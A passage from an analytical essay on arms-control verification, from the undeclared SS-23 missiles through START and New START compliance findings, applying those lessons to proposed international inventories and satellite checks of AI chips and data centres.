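Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have 24 each as well. The Soviet Union had transferred all 72 missiles about two years before it signed the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bulgaria, Slovakia Still Hold SS 23s* (1997). The transferred missiles equaled 30 percent of the number it declared.

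A German newspaper, not a satellite, was the first to report the missiles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *E. Germany Admits It Has Missiles Banned by Treaty* (1990). American satellites then found a launcher and a transporter but no missiles. By then, East Germany's new reformist government had begun to destroy the equipment. The missiles might have stayed hidden indefinitely if the old governments had survived, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Czechoslovakia Confirms It May Possess Banned SS-23s* (1990).

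American inspectors visited East Germany and Czechoslovakia in the summer of 1988, but they could enter only the declared Soviet bases. According to an inspection history hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, inspectors worked within a prescribed area for a limited time, while national technical means covered everything else. The Soviet Union had to move its own deployed SS-23s to elimination sites within 90 days of the treaty's entry into force. Any SS-23 in East Germany from September 1988 was therefore out of place, and the United States had about eighteen months to detect one by satellite.

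Moscow replied that it had sold or given the missiles away before signing, so it had no duty to destroy or report them. American officials thought this was probably true but unsatisfactory. The treaty required each party to eliminate "its" missiles, and the East European countries were not parties. Ronald Lehman, director of the American arms control agency, told senators he couldn't call the missiles illegal, "but we didn't know they were there, so they were covert".

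The Americans were angry partly because Moscow had objected so strongly in 1987 to West Germany's Pershing 1A missiles, which Chancellor Helmut Kohl then promised to scrap. But Washington had helped to create the gap. Richter says the Soviet Union wanted a multilateral treaty that would bind West Germany, but the United States insisted on a bilateral one. According to Hafemeister, the Americans also never asked whether Moscow had shared missiles with its allies, in part because they did not want to discuss the Pershings.

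In September 1991 the United States concluded that the Soviet Union had negotiated in bad faith and had an "undisclosed program of cooperation" with the three countries. It also found a probable but narrow violation of the rules for destroying reentry vehicles associated with such programmes. Some officials suspected that the Soviet military had left the missiles with friendly armies as a hedge, while others thought Moscow had lost track of them. Slovakia did not dismantle its missiles until October 2000, and Bulgaria destroyed its own in 2002 with American money, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty at a Glance*.

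Even an accurate data base would not have included these missiles, because the treaty did not require the parties to declare them. Displays, serial numbers and notices of movements would not have helped either, since they applied only to the two parties' own weapons.

### What it costs to keep a hidden force

The usual answer to fears of hidden missiles is that a missile is of little use by itself. A party has to build, guard and repair it and train a crew to fire it, and each of these activities can leave traces. Inspections keep a cheating party from using its declared bases and factories, and satellites may find the secret ones it uses instead.

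A hidden missile also has to stay out of sight every time it moves. Under START, one confirmed sighting of an undeclared missile outside the designated areas would have been clear evidence of a violation, however many missiles the country had in total. Bombers are even harder to hide because they are large (a B-1B is about 45 metres long) and a secret force would also need a large assembly hall, a long runway and somewhere to store its weapons.

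Secrecy may also make the weapons worse. Engineers normally flight-test missiles from a new production line, and a secret plant would have to skip these tests or disguise them. Experts disagreed about whether the Soviet Union would deploy missiles from a plant whose missiles had never been flight-tested. Some thought firing the stages on a test stand would be enough.

The Soviet Union could also have hidden mobile missiles built before START. The United States did not know exactly how many it had built by then, and monitors at factory gates could count only new ones. By 2011 the Congressional Research Service thought this mattered much less, because any hidden missiles would have been ageing for more than 15 years, probably without proper maintenance.

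Hiding missiles is easier if the country also has a legal force of the same type, because that force's workshops and crews can look after a few extra missiles. For monitoring purposes, the Office of Technology Assessment therefore preferred banning a whole type of mobile missile to capping it. It added that if negotiators banned only some types, the best ones to ban might be those with several warheads, because a country cheating with single-warhead missiles would have to hide many more of them to gain the same number of warheads.

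The SS-23s are hard to reconcile with the argument. The East German army had launchers, transporters and repair facilities for its missiles, and as far as the public record shows, American intelligence missed all of them for years. The force was small, and East Germany was not breaking any treaty, so it could train and maintain the force like any other unit. A much larger force, or one that depended on a secret factory, would probably have left more traces.

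### How much are empty pictures worth?

Amrom Katz, an American reconnaissance specialist, summed up the sceptics' case: "We have never found anything that the Soviets have successfully hidden" (quoted by Everard, in *ARMS CONTROL DISCOURSE*). Analysts know only about the hidden weapons whose concealment failed, so they cannot tell from their discoveries how many others they missed.

How far a lack of sightings should reassure anyone depends on the search. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a country has a hidden force. If a year of searching would find such a force nine times out of ten, and it finds nothing, the probability falls to

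(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) = 2.4 percent.

If the search would find the force only one time in ten, the same empty result lowers the probability only to about 18 percent, so the analyst learns little from it.

Nobody knew the true detection rate for undeclared sites. The Office of Technology Assessment concluded that no one could objectively calculate how likely a set of verification measures was to catch a given violation, and that confidence would remain "a matter of complex qualitative judgment". Humphrey claimed that American intelligence had undercounted both Soviet ICBMs and SLBMs during SALT I, although negotiators had chosen these weapons because satellites could count them.

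The sceptics' argument is weaker when applied to deterrence, because the risk of being caught may still deter a party from cheating even when it is too small to reassure the monitoring side.

### In time to respond

Since no search is complete, American officials defended treaties by a more modest standard, the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. Paul Nitze, an adviser to President Reagan, considered verification "effective" if the response would come soon enough to deny the other side the benefit of the violation. By this standard, a treaty can be verifiable even if a few missiles are never found.

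The standard depends on the speed of the violation as much as on the quality of the satellites. Suppose a country secretly deploys two extra missiles a month, and the other side needs two years to detect them. Humphrey complained that three compliance questions under SALT I had taken 7, 3 and 2.5 years to resolve after detection. Even with the shortest of these delays, and another year to deploy a response, the cheating country would have 66 months to deploy 132 extra missiles. These would add less than 3 percent to the 4,900 ballistic missile warheads that START allowed if each carried one warhead, and about 27 percent if each carried ten.

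In this example, the argument after detection takes longer than the search. A cooperative measure that makes a breach obvious, such as declaring a number that a photograph can disprove, can therefore save more time than a better camera. A legal reserve leaves much less time, because its owner can openly build the missiles, which is the slow part, and has nothing to hide until it starts loading them.

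People also disagreed about which violations were significant. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* lists the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, built in breach of the ABM Treaty, among the most serious. Hafemeister agrees that the radar was a clear violation but denies that it would have significantly helped the Soviets shoot down American missiles. Some critics thought the question hardly mattered because they expected the United States to lack the means or the will to respond to any violation it found.

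In 1992, Secretary of State James Baker repeated Nitze's definition to the Senate and added that verification should also reveal patterns of marginal violations that posed no immediate risk. The SS-23s would have been a hard test of that added requirement. There were only 72, spread over three countries, and the United States had learned of them from the press and their owners.

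## How much confidence did cooperation add?

Nobody can tell from START's record how much confidence any single measure added, because the parties used all of them at once. If an American analyst in 1996 was sure how many SS-25s were at a Russian base, that confidence might have come from the treaty's database, an open display, the serial numbers an inspector had read a month earlier, or satellite photographs that the United States would have taken anyway. The Congressional Research Service describes a verifiable treaty as an "interlocking web" of provisions and observes that no treaty relies on any one of them.

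Some treaties, however, had fewer verification measures, and others lost them one at a time. SALT II had declarations and visible differences but no inspectors. Under New START, inspections stopped in March 2020, while data exchanges and notifications continued for almost three years until Russia ended them. These cases don't isolate the effect of any one measure, because American sensors improved between 1979 and 2024 and relations between the two governments got much worse after 2020, which affected both what Russia did and what American officials were willing to say about it.

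### SALT II, with no inspectors

SALT II is the weakest of these comparisons because the treaty never took effect, so the Soviet Union never had to update its declared totals. The United States had only those ageing totals, rules about what its satellites should see, and whatever telemetry it could still read.

The disputes that followed were mostly about things those sources could not show, such as the throw-weight of the SS-25. In January 1984 President Reagan also reported a probable violation of the ban on the SS-16, which was easily confused with the SS-20. He cited activity at the Plesetsk test range but conceded that the evidence was ambiguous. The ban made the question simpler, but someone still had to identify the missile, and an inspector at the site could probably have done so within a few hours.

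### The argument of 2010

START provided the missing inspectors, and as it neared expiry, senators who would later disagree about its successor, New START, agreed that its verification rules were worth having. Richard Lugar, who supported New START, warned that losing START would add to distrust. Jon Kyl, who opposed New START, said in November 2009 that each country would lose information about the other's forces. The two governments also valued the rules but wanted them to cost less and disrupt military operations less often.

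New START kept the database, the serial numbers and a smaller set of inspections. It dropped the right to request open displays, the permanent monitors at missile plants, the cap on spare mobile missiles and most of the telemetry sharing.

According to the Congressional Research Service, some critics doubted that the United States would learn enough to confirm Russian compliance, while others feared that Russia would learn too much about American forces. Because the measures were reciprocal, restoring the displays or the full set of tapes would have eased the first concern but worsened the second.

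The critics' best evidence concerned what Russia could do quickly, because the dropped measures had helped American analysts judge the capacity of new missiles and the number in storage. Inspections would not fully make up for the loss, because American inspectors could look under the nose cones of only ten deployed missiles a year. If one missile in twenty carried an extra warhead, ten random checks would have a 40 percent chance of finding at least one.

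Defenders replied that START's measures had suited START's limits. New START's data exchange was better suited to counting loaded warheads. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) says that twice a year each side had to declare its total deployed warheads, separate totals for ICBMs and SLBMs, and the number at each missile or submarine base open to inspection. When inspectors arrived at a base, the host also had to state the number of reentry vehicles on every deployed missile there, and the inspectors chose one missile to inspect. START had never required such extensive disclosure of actual loads.

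The defenders could soon cite New START's record as well. In its first eleven months, the two governments exchanged more than 1,700 notifications, and American teams conducted 16 inspections in Russia.

### Six messages a day

The parties to New START exchanged 21,293 notifications in the treaty's first ten years, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm. That is nearly six a day. Much less public information exists about START's displays because the parties had agreed not to publish the requests for them.

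Many of the notifications reported routine changes, but these could be large. Between March and September 2020, the two countries' deployed warheads rose by a combined 205 and their launchers by 45. A military planner who knew only the totals might have taken this for the start of a build-up. SIPRI attributes the changes to launchers going in and out of maintenance or upgrades, and both countries stayed within the limits. Notifications let each government follow such movements of individual missiles as they happened.

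New START's joint commission, the Bilateral Consultative Commission, dealt with procedural problems. In one agreement, it gave the parties 120 days instead of 65 to discuss each year's telemetry exchange. START's commission had handled the more substantive dispute over the covers on B-1 bombers.

One lasting complaint concerned American submarines. To meet New START's limits, the US Navy disabled four of the 24 launch tubes on each Ohio-class missile submarine. TWZ, a defence news site, reports that Russian officials doubted they could regularly verify that the Navy had not reversed the changes. The changes were indeed reversible. In July 2025 Congress provided $62 million to convert the tubes back after 1 March 2026, according to the Federation of American Scientists, which expects the work to take at least several months and possibly years.

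### Data without inspections

Both governments stopped inspections in March 2020 because of the coronavirus, according to PBS, and the commission last met in October 2021. The two sides continued to exchange data and notifications. The State Department had to tell Congress every year whether it could certify that Russia was complying with the treaty, so its answers are a rough measure of American confidence after inspections and meetings stopped.

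| Year covered | What Russia still provided | Certified? | American finding on the limit of 1,550 deployed warheads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Data and notifications, with inspections until March | Yes | Within the general certification |
| 2021 | Data and notifications | Yes | Within the general certification |
| 2022 | Data and notifications | No | Unable to determine compliance for the whole year; probably under the limit at the end |
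| 2023 | Notifications until 28 February | No | Probably did not exceed the limit |
| 2024 | None of these | No | No large-scale excess; possibly a small one for part of the year |

The certifications for 2020 and 2021 may be weak evidence that data and satellites were enough without inspectors. Inspectors had been at Russian bases as recently as early 2020, and because both sides had agreed to pause inspections, Washington had no refusal to complain about. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Lodges Arms Control, Nonproliferation Concerns* notes that the first certification came despite "implementation-related questions" that the department did not specify. Schneider (2022), a former Pentagon official who thought the whole approach was wrong, cites the second in *Trust Without Verification*.

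In August 2022 the United States announced that it intended to carry out an inspection. In response, Russia invoked a clause that temporarily exempted all its facilities (Korda, 2023, *If Arms Control Collapses, US and Russian Strategic Nuclear Arsenals Could Double*). The State Department concluded that Russia had broken its duty to admit inspectors, which was enough to prevent certification regardless of how many warheads Russia had.

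The department was "unable to make a determination" that Russia had stayed within the warhead limit throughout 2022, because Russia was very close to the limit and American inspectors could not "spot-check" its declarations (The Washington Times, 2023). Russia had declared 1,549 warheads that September, one fewer than the treaty allowed. The department treated this as a concern rather than a violation, and according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START*, it thought Russia was probably under the limit at the end of the year.

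The closeness to the limit mattered a great deal because an independent estimate accurate to within one percent has a margin of about 15 warheads either way at this level. Such an estimate cannot distinguish 1,549 from 1,564, though it would easily rule out 1,700. The United States had 1,419 deployed warheads in March 2023, so Russian analysts could have misjudged that force by 9 percent and still correctly concluded that it was legal. The confidence that a given set of satellites and declarations can provide therefore depends partly on the monitored party, which can make verification easier by leaving some room below the limit.

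### After the suspension

Russia stopped sending data and notifications on 28 February 2023. The United States responded by withholding its data updates starting in March and its notifications starting in June, so each government then relied mainly on its own sensors to monitor the other.

The United States retained some confidence in its assessments. As of July 2023, the State Department saw no significant Russian activity above the limits, but it warned that its confidence "will diminish over time", as quoted in Defence Blog's *U.S. State Dept says Russia has failed to create strategic imbalance*. For 2023 as a whole, it judged that Russia "likely did not exceed" the warhead limit.

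Lawfare, a site on law and national security, pointed out that this was more favourable to Russia than the finding for 2022, even though the United States now had less information. The published reports do not explain the difference. Russia may have had fewer warheads loaded that year, perhaps because a submarine was in overhaul, which would have given analysts more room for error. The judgements did not weaken in step with the loss of cooperation.

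The U.S. State Department had "high confidence" that Russia did not engage in large-scale activity above the limits in 2024. But it thought that Russia had probably spent a good part of the year near the warhead limit and might have gone slightly over it at times. The department called this a serious compliance concern and put the details in a classified annex. It also judged that Russia's violations did not threaten American national security.

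According to the Federation of American Scientists, the judgement about a possible small excess rested on national technical means, not visits. So even without current declarations, tapes or inspections, American intelligence could rule out a large violation and came close enough to the true number to suspect a small one. This is a stronger result than the Cold War literature would suggest.

Some of the confidence in 2024 came from earlier cooperation rather than from satellites. By then the United States had received more than a quarter of a century of declarations under START and New START, and its inspectors had spent much of that time checking them. Analysts knew where the bases were and what each type of missile usually carried, and they had a Russian total from September 2022 to start from. A country that had never exchanged data would not have had these advantages. The old data will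 become less useful as Russia replaces its missiles and changes their loads.

The department said that, for checking the warhead limit, it lacked the twice-yearly warhead totals, the counts of reentry vehicles during inspections, and the notices of missiles entering or leaving deployment. When a Russian submarine goes into long-term maintenance, for example, its missiles come off and their warheads no longer count toward the limit. Satellite images may well show the submarine in the yard, but the notice identifies which missiles have come off.

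Telemetry is not on that list. The department separately found Russia in breach for refusing to discuss the telemetry exchange, and no exchange took place in 2024, but it did not connect this with its uncertainty about warheads. This supports the argument made in 2010 that telemetry was not needed to verify New START's limits. It does not answer the critics' other point, about judging what Russia could do once the limits were gone.

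The department told Congress that even full cooperation, with data, notifications and inspections, "would not have eliminated all uncertainty" about the number of deployed warheads, though it considered these measures uniquely valuable. It also thought that the risk of a bad inspection result discouraged false declarations. If that is right, Russia's data for 2021 and 2022 deserved slightly less confidence than the same figures would have in 2019, because inspectors were unlikely to check them.

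Some critics distrust the department's reassurances. Dodge (2025), in *Next Steps in Arms Control*, accuses it of avoiding the subject of Russian cheating until events force it to pay attention. She also quotes General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American strategic forces when New START was signed, as saying that secret deployments would concern him because of "the political significance of deliberate Russian cheating". On that view, a hidden excess of ten warheads matters even if it has no military effect, and satellites were least able to confirm or rule out an excess that small.

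### December 2026

New START expired on 5 February 2026. The previous September, Russia had offered to observe the treaty's central limits for another year, without verification, and the United States never formally replied. Six days after the treaty expired, Foreign Minister Sergei Lavrov told the Russian parliament that Russia would stay within the limits for as long as the United States did, according to Liang. Lavrov added that he had reason to believe the United States was in no hurry to exceed them.

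The position was no more formal by the autumn. Sputnik's *CSTO Regret That Russia's Idea to Keep Status Quo of New START* (2026) reports that in November, Russia and its partners in the Collective Security Treaty Organization, a military alliance, expressed regret that Russia's proposal to preserve the status quo had not been carried out. Lavrov's statement is a promise about numbers, and New START no longer requires either government to give the other those numbers.

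The United States and Russia still seem to notify each other of missile launches. In August 2026, 41 countries including the United States called on others to give at least 24 hours' warning before launching ICBMs, SLBMs or space rockets. The Russian foreign ministry replied that the appeal was not meant for Russia, which already exchanges such notices with the United States, according to the Russian state broadcaster RT's report *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026). These notices reduce the risk that someone mistakes a test for an attack, and they let the other side have its sensors ready in time. They don't show how many missiles or warheads a country has deployed.

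On 19 November, Presidents Trump, Putin and Xi met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that their joint statement set out no steps towards limits. Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia must first make deep cuts, but it is unclear whether the omission is significant.

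With inspections politically out of reach, some analysts are again asking, as in 1972, what a treaty could verify from outside. *Inspections without Inspectors* (Morić and Korda, 2025) proposes an agreement based on "cooperative technical means". According to the Federation of American Scientists, where Korda works, the parties would use government or commercial remote sensing to verify the numbers of fixed and mobile ICBM launchers and of SLBM launchers, and to track the number and location of each other's heavy bombers. The Federation still considers inspections and formal data exchanges preferable.

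Mobile launchers are the notable addition to what the negotiators of 1972 thought they could count. The warheads loaded on missiles still can't be counted from orbit, and they are what Russia and the United States could now increase fastest. The Federation of American Scientists estimates that Russia could add about 400 warheads to its existing ICBMs and another 200 to 300 to its submarine missiles. The United States could realistically add 400 to 500 to its submarines alone. Neither country would need new launchers to do this, so the number of launchers counted from orbit would stay the same.

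Loading more warheads onto the American submarines would take many months, because each would have to return to port in turn. A satellite could photograph every visit, but a submarine collecting warheads looks much like one coming in for repairs.

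## What could a declared inventory of AI chips and data centres borrow?

A data centre poses much the same problem as a closed missile silo, because a satellite can photograph the building but not what is inside. Companies train and run AI models on specialised processors called AI chips, which they install by the tens of thousands in halls that resemble warehouses. If governments agreed to limit this computing power, each would want to know how many chips the others had and where. Several researchers have proposed that governments begin as the START negotiators did, with a declared list for satellites and inspectors to check.

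### What shows from above

Much of the public evidence comes from Epoch AI, a research group that keeps an open database of AI data centres. Its *Methodology* names three features that together distinguish these buildings from warehouses and factories. Cooling units with fans stand on the roof or around the walls, because the chips give off so much heat. Backup generators, usually diesel, sit in rows beside the building. A substation connects the site to the grid, though in China it is often roofed. To count the fans, analysts need images with a resolution of about 30 centimetres, which General Maksimov said Soviet satellites could already achieve in 1989.

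Construction is easier to follow than operation. Free satellite images with ten-metre pixels show cleared land and new buildings, and analysts can compare their dates with the owner's announcements. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* does this for a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The builder, Khazna, reported on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and the steel was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it clearly could not meet its original plan to open by the third quarter of 2025.

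Cooling equipment is the best clue to how much computing equipment a finished building can hold. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling has to match the electrical load. Epoch AI has fitted a model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. An analyst identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and measures or counts their fans. The model then estimates how much heat the units can remove. Allowing for heat from power supplies and lighting gives the IT power, which is the power available to the computing equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, this method gave an estimate of 210.5 megawatts of cooling from seven towers with two fans each, almost exactly what a permit document indicated.

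The method can fail badly if the analyst misidentifies the equipment. Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for evaporative towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious fans outside, though a single building can house tens of thousands of chips. Epoch AI expects 80 percent of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

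Even an exact figure for a data centre's power would not show how many chips it holds, what type they are, or who is using them. Images taken during construction may show how many rows of racks a hall will have, but the roof then hides whether anyone has filled them.

### Huawei's site at Horinger

Estimating a chip count from a photograph takes many steps. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) looked at three zones of nearly identical three-storey buildings on a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. They left out the buildings in the North zone, which had few cooling towers and so seemed unlikely to house powerful AI chips. Four apparently complete buildings in the other zones had dense cooling, enough for 286 megawatts of IT power.

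They then had to work out which buildings were running. One sign was water vapour above a cooling tower. Another was a coloured "ghost" around a fan, which indicates that the fan was moving when the satellite took the picture. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives the resulting timeline, with computing capacity measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common AI chip.

| Date | Main evidence for the newest building | Buildings running | Estimated capacity |
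|---|---|---|---|
| 11 June 2025 | Structure complete, fans moving | 1 | 19,000 |
| 12 May 2026 | Fans moving, cars parked in front | 2 | 41,000 |
| 18 August 2026 | Structure complete, fans moving | 3 | 81,000 |
| 22 December 2026 (forecast) | Local government notice of completion, plus three months to install servers | 4 | 104,000 |

Cottier and Bye inferred the type of chip from estimates of Huawei's sales, assuming that four months pass between sale and use. They estimated that the three working buildings hold about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their 90 percent confidence interval for the total runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents, a nearly fourfold range. The estimate is precise enough to support their main finding, that Horinger has about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It would be little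 help in deciding whether a declaration of 81,000 H100-equivalents was honest.

Cooling equipment also shows only how many chips a building could support. Racks in the Horinger area are reportedly about 76 percent occupied, so Epoch AI scales its estimates down to match, putting the three working buildings at 170 megawatts. If Huawei filled the empty racks, the number of chips in those buildings could rise from 113,000 to almost 149,000 without any visible change outside.

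### What the list would contain

An inventory modelled on START would have an entry for each facility, with its coordinates and a site diagram marking every hall, substation and row of generators. Each entry would also list the number and type of chips in each hall, the number of spares in storage and the most power the site could draw. An annex would describe each type of chip, and a separate list would give serial numbers. Governments would report each transfer or new hall at the time and replace the whole inventory at fixed intervals.

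The fullest draft of such a scheme comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and bring chips into declared, monitored facilities. Its commentary cites START's exchange of coordinates and site diagrams as a precedent.

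| | START | Draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| What the parties declare | Missiles, launchers and bombers, by facility | Every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, by location |
| First full data after entry into force | Within 30 days | Within 120 days |
| Full updates | Every six months | At least every 90 days |
| Serial numbers | ICBMs for mobile launchers | All chips in declared clusters, where numbers are available |
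| Transfers | Notice to the other side | 14 days' notice, and approval by an international technical body |
| Disposal | Agreed procedures, some of them left for satellites to check | Supervised destruction, with a certificate |

The draft departs most from START by requiring approval for moves, whereas a START party only had to notify the other side. The draft would also let the technical body order a country to consolidate its chips if they were in too many places to monitor. Large data centres could stay in place and in private hands, while owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely.

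Scher and colleagues also borrow from the rules of 1972. Their proposal would bar parties from concealing chips or splitting up clusters to avoid declaring them, and the commentary cites the old bans on interfering with national technical means. Their definition of national technical means includes cyber capabilities as well as satellites and thermal imagery. Governments may find the cyber capabilities hard to accept, because the owner of a data centre cannot easily tell whether an intruder is counting chips or stealing a model.

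Frequent updates matter more for chips than they did for missiles. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* measures growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. At that rate, the world total rises by about 80 percent in six months and by a third in 90 days. Horinger's capacity doubled in the 98 days between 12 May and 18 August 2026. A START-style update every six months could have missed that change, so the inventory would depend on prompt notices of new halls.

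Other proposals track chips instead of buildings. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a registry that follows each advanced chip from the factory to its destruction. Reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to start it. If a chip disappeared, its last recorded holder would be responsible, which would give every company in the chain a reason to watch its customers. Auditors would check the registry at random.

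*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) likewise recommends tracking chips over searching for secret data centres, partly because developers can increasingly train one model across several smaller sites. *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), treats finding hidden data centres as a separate problem from checking declared ones. Its proposed verification relies mainly on security features in chips, devices attached to them, whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work, and it ranks satellite images among the less robust supplements. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends imagery as only one part of a future agreement.

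### A power check

Suppose a site declares 100,000 chips that draw 1.4 kilowatts each. This is a realistic figure, since Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* describes a rack of 72 Nvidia chips that uses over 100 kilowatts. If cooling and other overheads add 20 percent, the site should need

100,000 × 1.4 kW × 1.2 = 168 MW.

An analyst who counts the cooling units and estimates 300 megawatts has good grounds to ask for an explanation. An estimate of 168 megawatts is consistent with the declaration but does not confirm it. If that estimate could be wrong by 20 percent, the true figure could be from about 134 to 202 megawatts. Each chip accounts for 1.68 kilowatts, so an error of 33.6 megawatts means the site could hold up to 20,000 more or fewer chips than the estimate implies.

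The assumptions add to the uncertainty. The table shows how many chips would fit an estimate of 168 megawatts if one of them changed:

| Assumption | Chips that fit 168 MW |
|---|---|
| The estimate is within 20 percent | 80,000 to 120,000 |
| The estimate is within a factor of 1.4, as 80 percent of Epoch AI's are | 71,000 to 140,000 |
| Overhead is 40 percent, Epoch AI's default for operators other than the largest cloud companies | About 86,000 |
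| Other computing equipment uses a further 14 percent | About 88,000 |

The check is even weaker on the type of chip, so an owner who wanted to hide capacity would do better to misstate the type than the number. Epoch AI's figures for Horinger imply about 1.5 kilowatts for each Huawei chip, close to the per-chip figure for the Nvidia rack. But Nvidia's B200 has about 2.5 times the computing capacity of an H100, while Huawei's 910C has about 0.76 times. A hall declared to hold 100,000 910Cs could therefore hold about as many B200s, with more than three times the capacity, and need about the same cooling.

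Epoch AI compared six estimates of the power for each building at the OpenAI site in Abilene, Texas, some from company statements and some from its own models. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. Under a treaty, the owner could narrow the range by declaring the site's electrical connection and letting inspectors read the meter.

### What production and sales records could add

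Chip makers' records would also narrow the gap. Suppose they show that the site's owner has bought 270,000 chips of the declared type, and inspectors have confirmed 168,000 of them at the owner's other sites, so at most 102,000 can be at this one. The records would then reduce the possible surplus from 20,000, which the satellite estimate allowed, to 2,000. To hide more, the owner would need a seller willing to leave sales out of its records.

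The same arithmetic works for a whole country. The chips it has made and imported, minus those it has exported or scrapped under supervision, should equal the number it declares. If makers have delivered two million chips and the declared sites hold 1.95 million, someone has to account for the other 50,000. They may be in transit, in repair shops or in an undeclared data centre. Satellites cannot give this warning about a building they have not found. But even a 1 percent error in the national records would again come to 20,000 chips.

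Outsiders already make rough estimates of where the world's AI chips are. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* links to a database that does this using customs and production data. Cottier and Bye also compared their figure for Horinger with sales of Huawei's 910C chip. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have used about 11 percent of them by August, which they found plausible. This comparison is not an independent check, because they had used the same sales data to decide which chips were there.

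START put monitors at the gates of missile plants to verify such accounts. Scher and colleagues propose monitoring AI chips from fabrication through testing and packaging to installation, and halting production at any plant where monitoring is not feasible.

### Serial numbers on chips

Satellites cannot read serial numbers on chips or missiles, so inspectors would have to visit. They would need two kinds of check. Looking up randomly chosen chips in the owner's list could reveal chips that were never declared, and asking to see chips chosen at random from the list could reveal that some are missing. Extra missiles were the main concern under START, but missing chips matter too, because they may be running in a secret data centre. By the sampling arithmetic used for missiles, 300 random checks from the list would have a 95 percent chance of catching an owner who had removed 1,000 of 100,000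 chips.

The owner could put a missing chip's number on a broken one. To prevent this, a chip could prove its identity with a secret key stored inside it. Inspectors could use the same key to check the chip's location remotely. A trusted server would send the chip a challenge and time the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies within two milliseconds cannot be more than 300 kilometres away. A slow reply proves little, since the network may be congested. Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else, and think existing chips would probably need better protection against tampering.

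Maintenance would also generate a lot of paperwork. If 3 percent of the chips at the example site failed each year, staff would replace about eight a day. Under the draft treaty, a broken chip counts as working until officials certify its destruction, and every transfer needs 14 days' notice. A workable version would have to let owners report such changes in batches.

### Undeclared data centres

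The Soviet Union declared 2,500 missiles and bombers under START. The example site alone has 40 times as many chips, and a small fraction of them would be enough to break the proposed limit. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10^24 operations. Larger clusters take proportionally less time if they work as efficiently:

| Undeclared cluster, in H100-equivalents | Could others find it, according to Scher and colleagues? | Time to 10^24 operations |
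|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | Probably | 28 hours |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days |
| 100 | Perhaps only with great difficulty | 4 months |
| 16 | Legal without declaration | 2 years |

A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 400 of Nvidia's B200s. These fit in six racks, take up about three square metres of floor and draw about 0.7 megawatts, including 20 percent overhead. An ordinary office building could house such a cluster without an unusual row of fans. By comparison, the 20,000 chips that the power check leaves uncertain would be equivalent to 50,000 H100s if they were B200s. A government might therefore find it safer to hide a large surplus at a declared site than to build a secret site.

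Epoch AI estimated on 3 December 2026 that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity (range 30 to 79 percent). The rest may be missing only because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites opened since 2024. But it finds many sites through company announcements, news reports and permits, which a secret project would avoid producing, and it says it misses many data centres below 100 megawatts. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can reliably find even large data centres in imagery without knowing where to look.

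Under START, one clear picture of a mobile missile in the wrong place could prove a violation, but a picture of an unlisted building with cooling towers would not prove that a country was hiding AI chips, because the building may hold ordinary servers. Inspectors would have to go inside, and the draft treaty provides for challenge inspections for that purpose.

#### Chips made before the baseline

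Chips that already exist are the hardest to account for, as were the mobile missiles built before START monitors arrived at the factory gates. Scher and colleagues would look for existing chips through sales records, mandatory reports, power monitoring and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. They also consider a staged baseline, in which governments declare sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents within ten days and those above 10,000 within the next 30 days. This would let the workload grow with the inspectors' capacity, but it would give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

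The problem might shrink over time. If world capacity keeps doubling every seven months, the chips that exist at the baseline will make up an eighth of the total after 21 months and about 3 percent after three years. Belfield adds that stockpiling advanced chips is of limited use because new generations soon make them uncompetitive.

Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of hidden chips, not on their share of the total. Their objection is the stronger one under the treaty they propose, because that treaty could cap chip production and so slow the growth that makes old chips unimportant. They also cite an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of AI capability to a third each year. At that rate, a hidden cluster would become more useful as it aged, unless the treaty also stopped research into such methods, as theirs is meant to.

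#### A narrow supply chain

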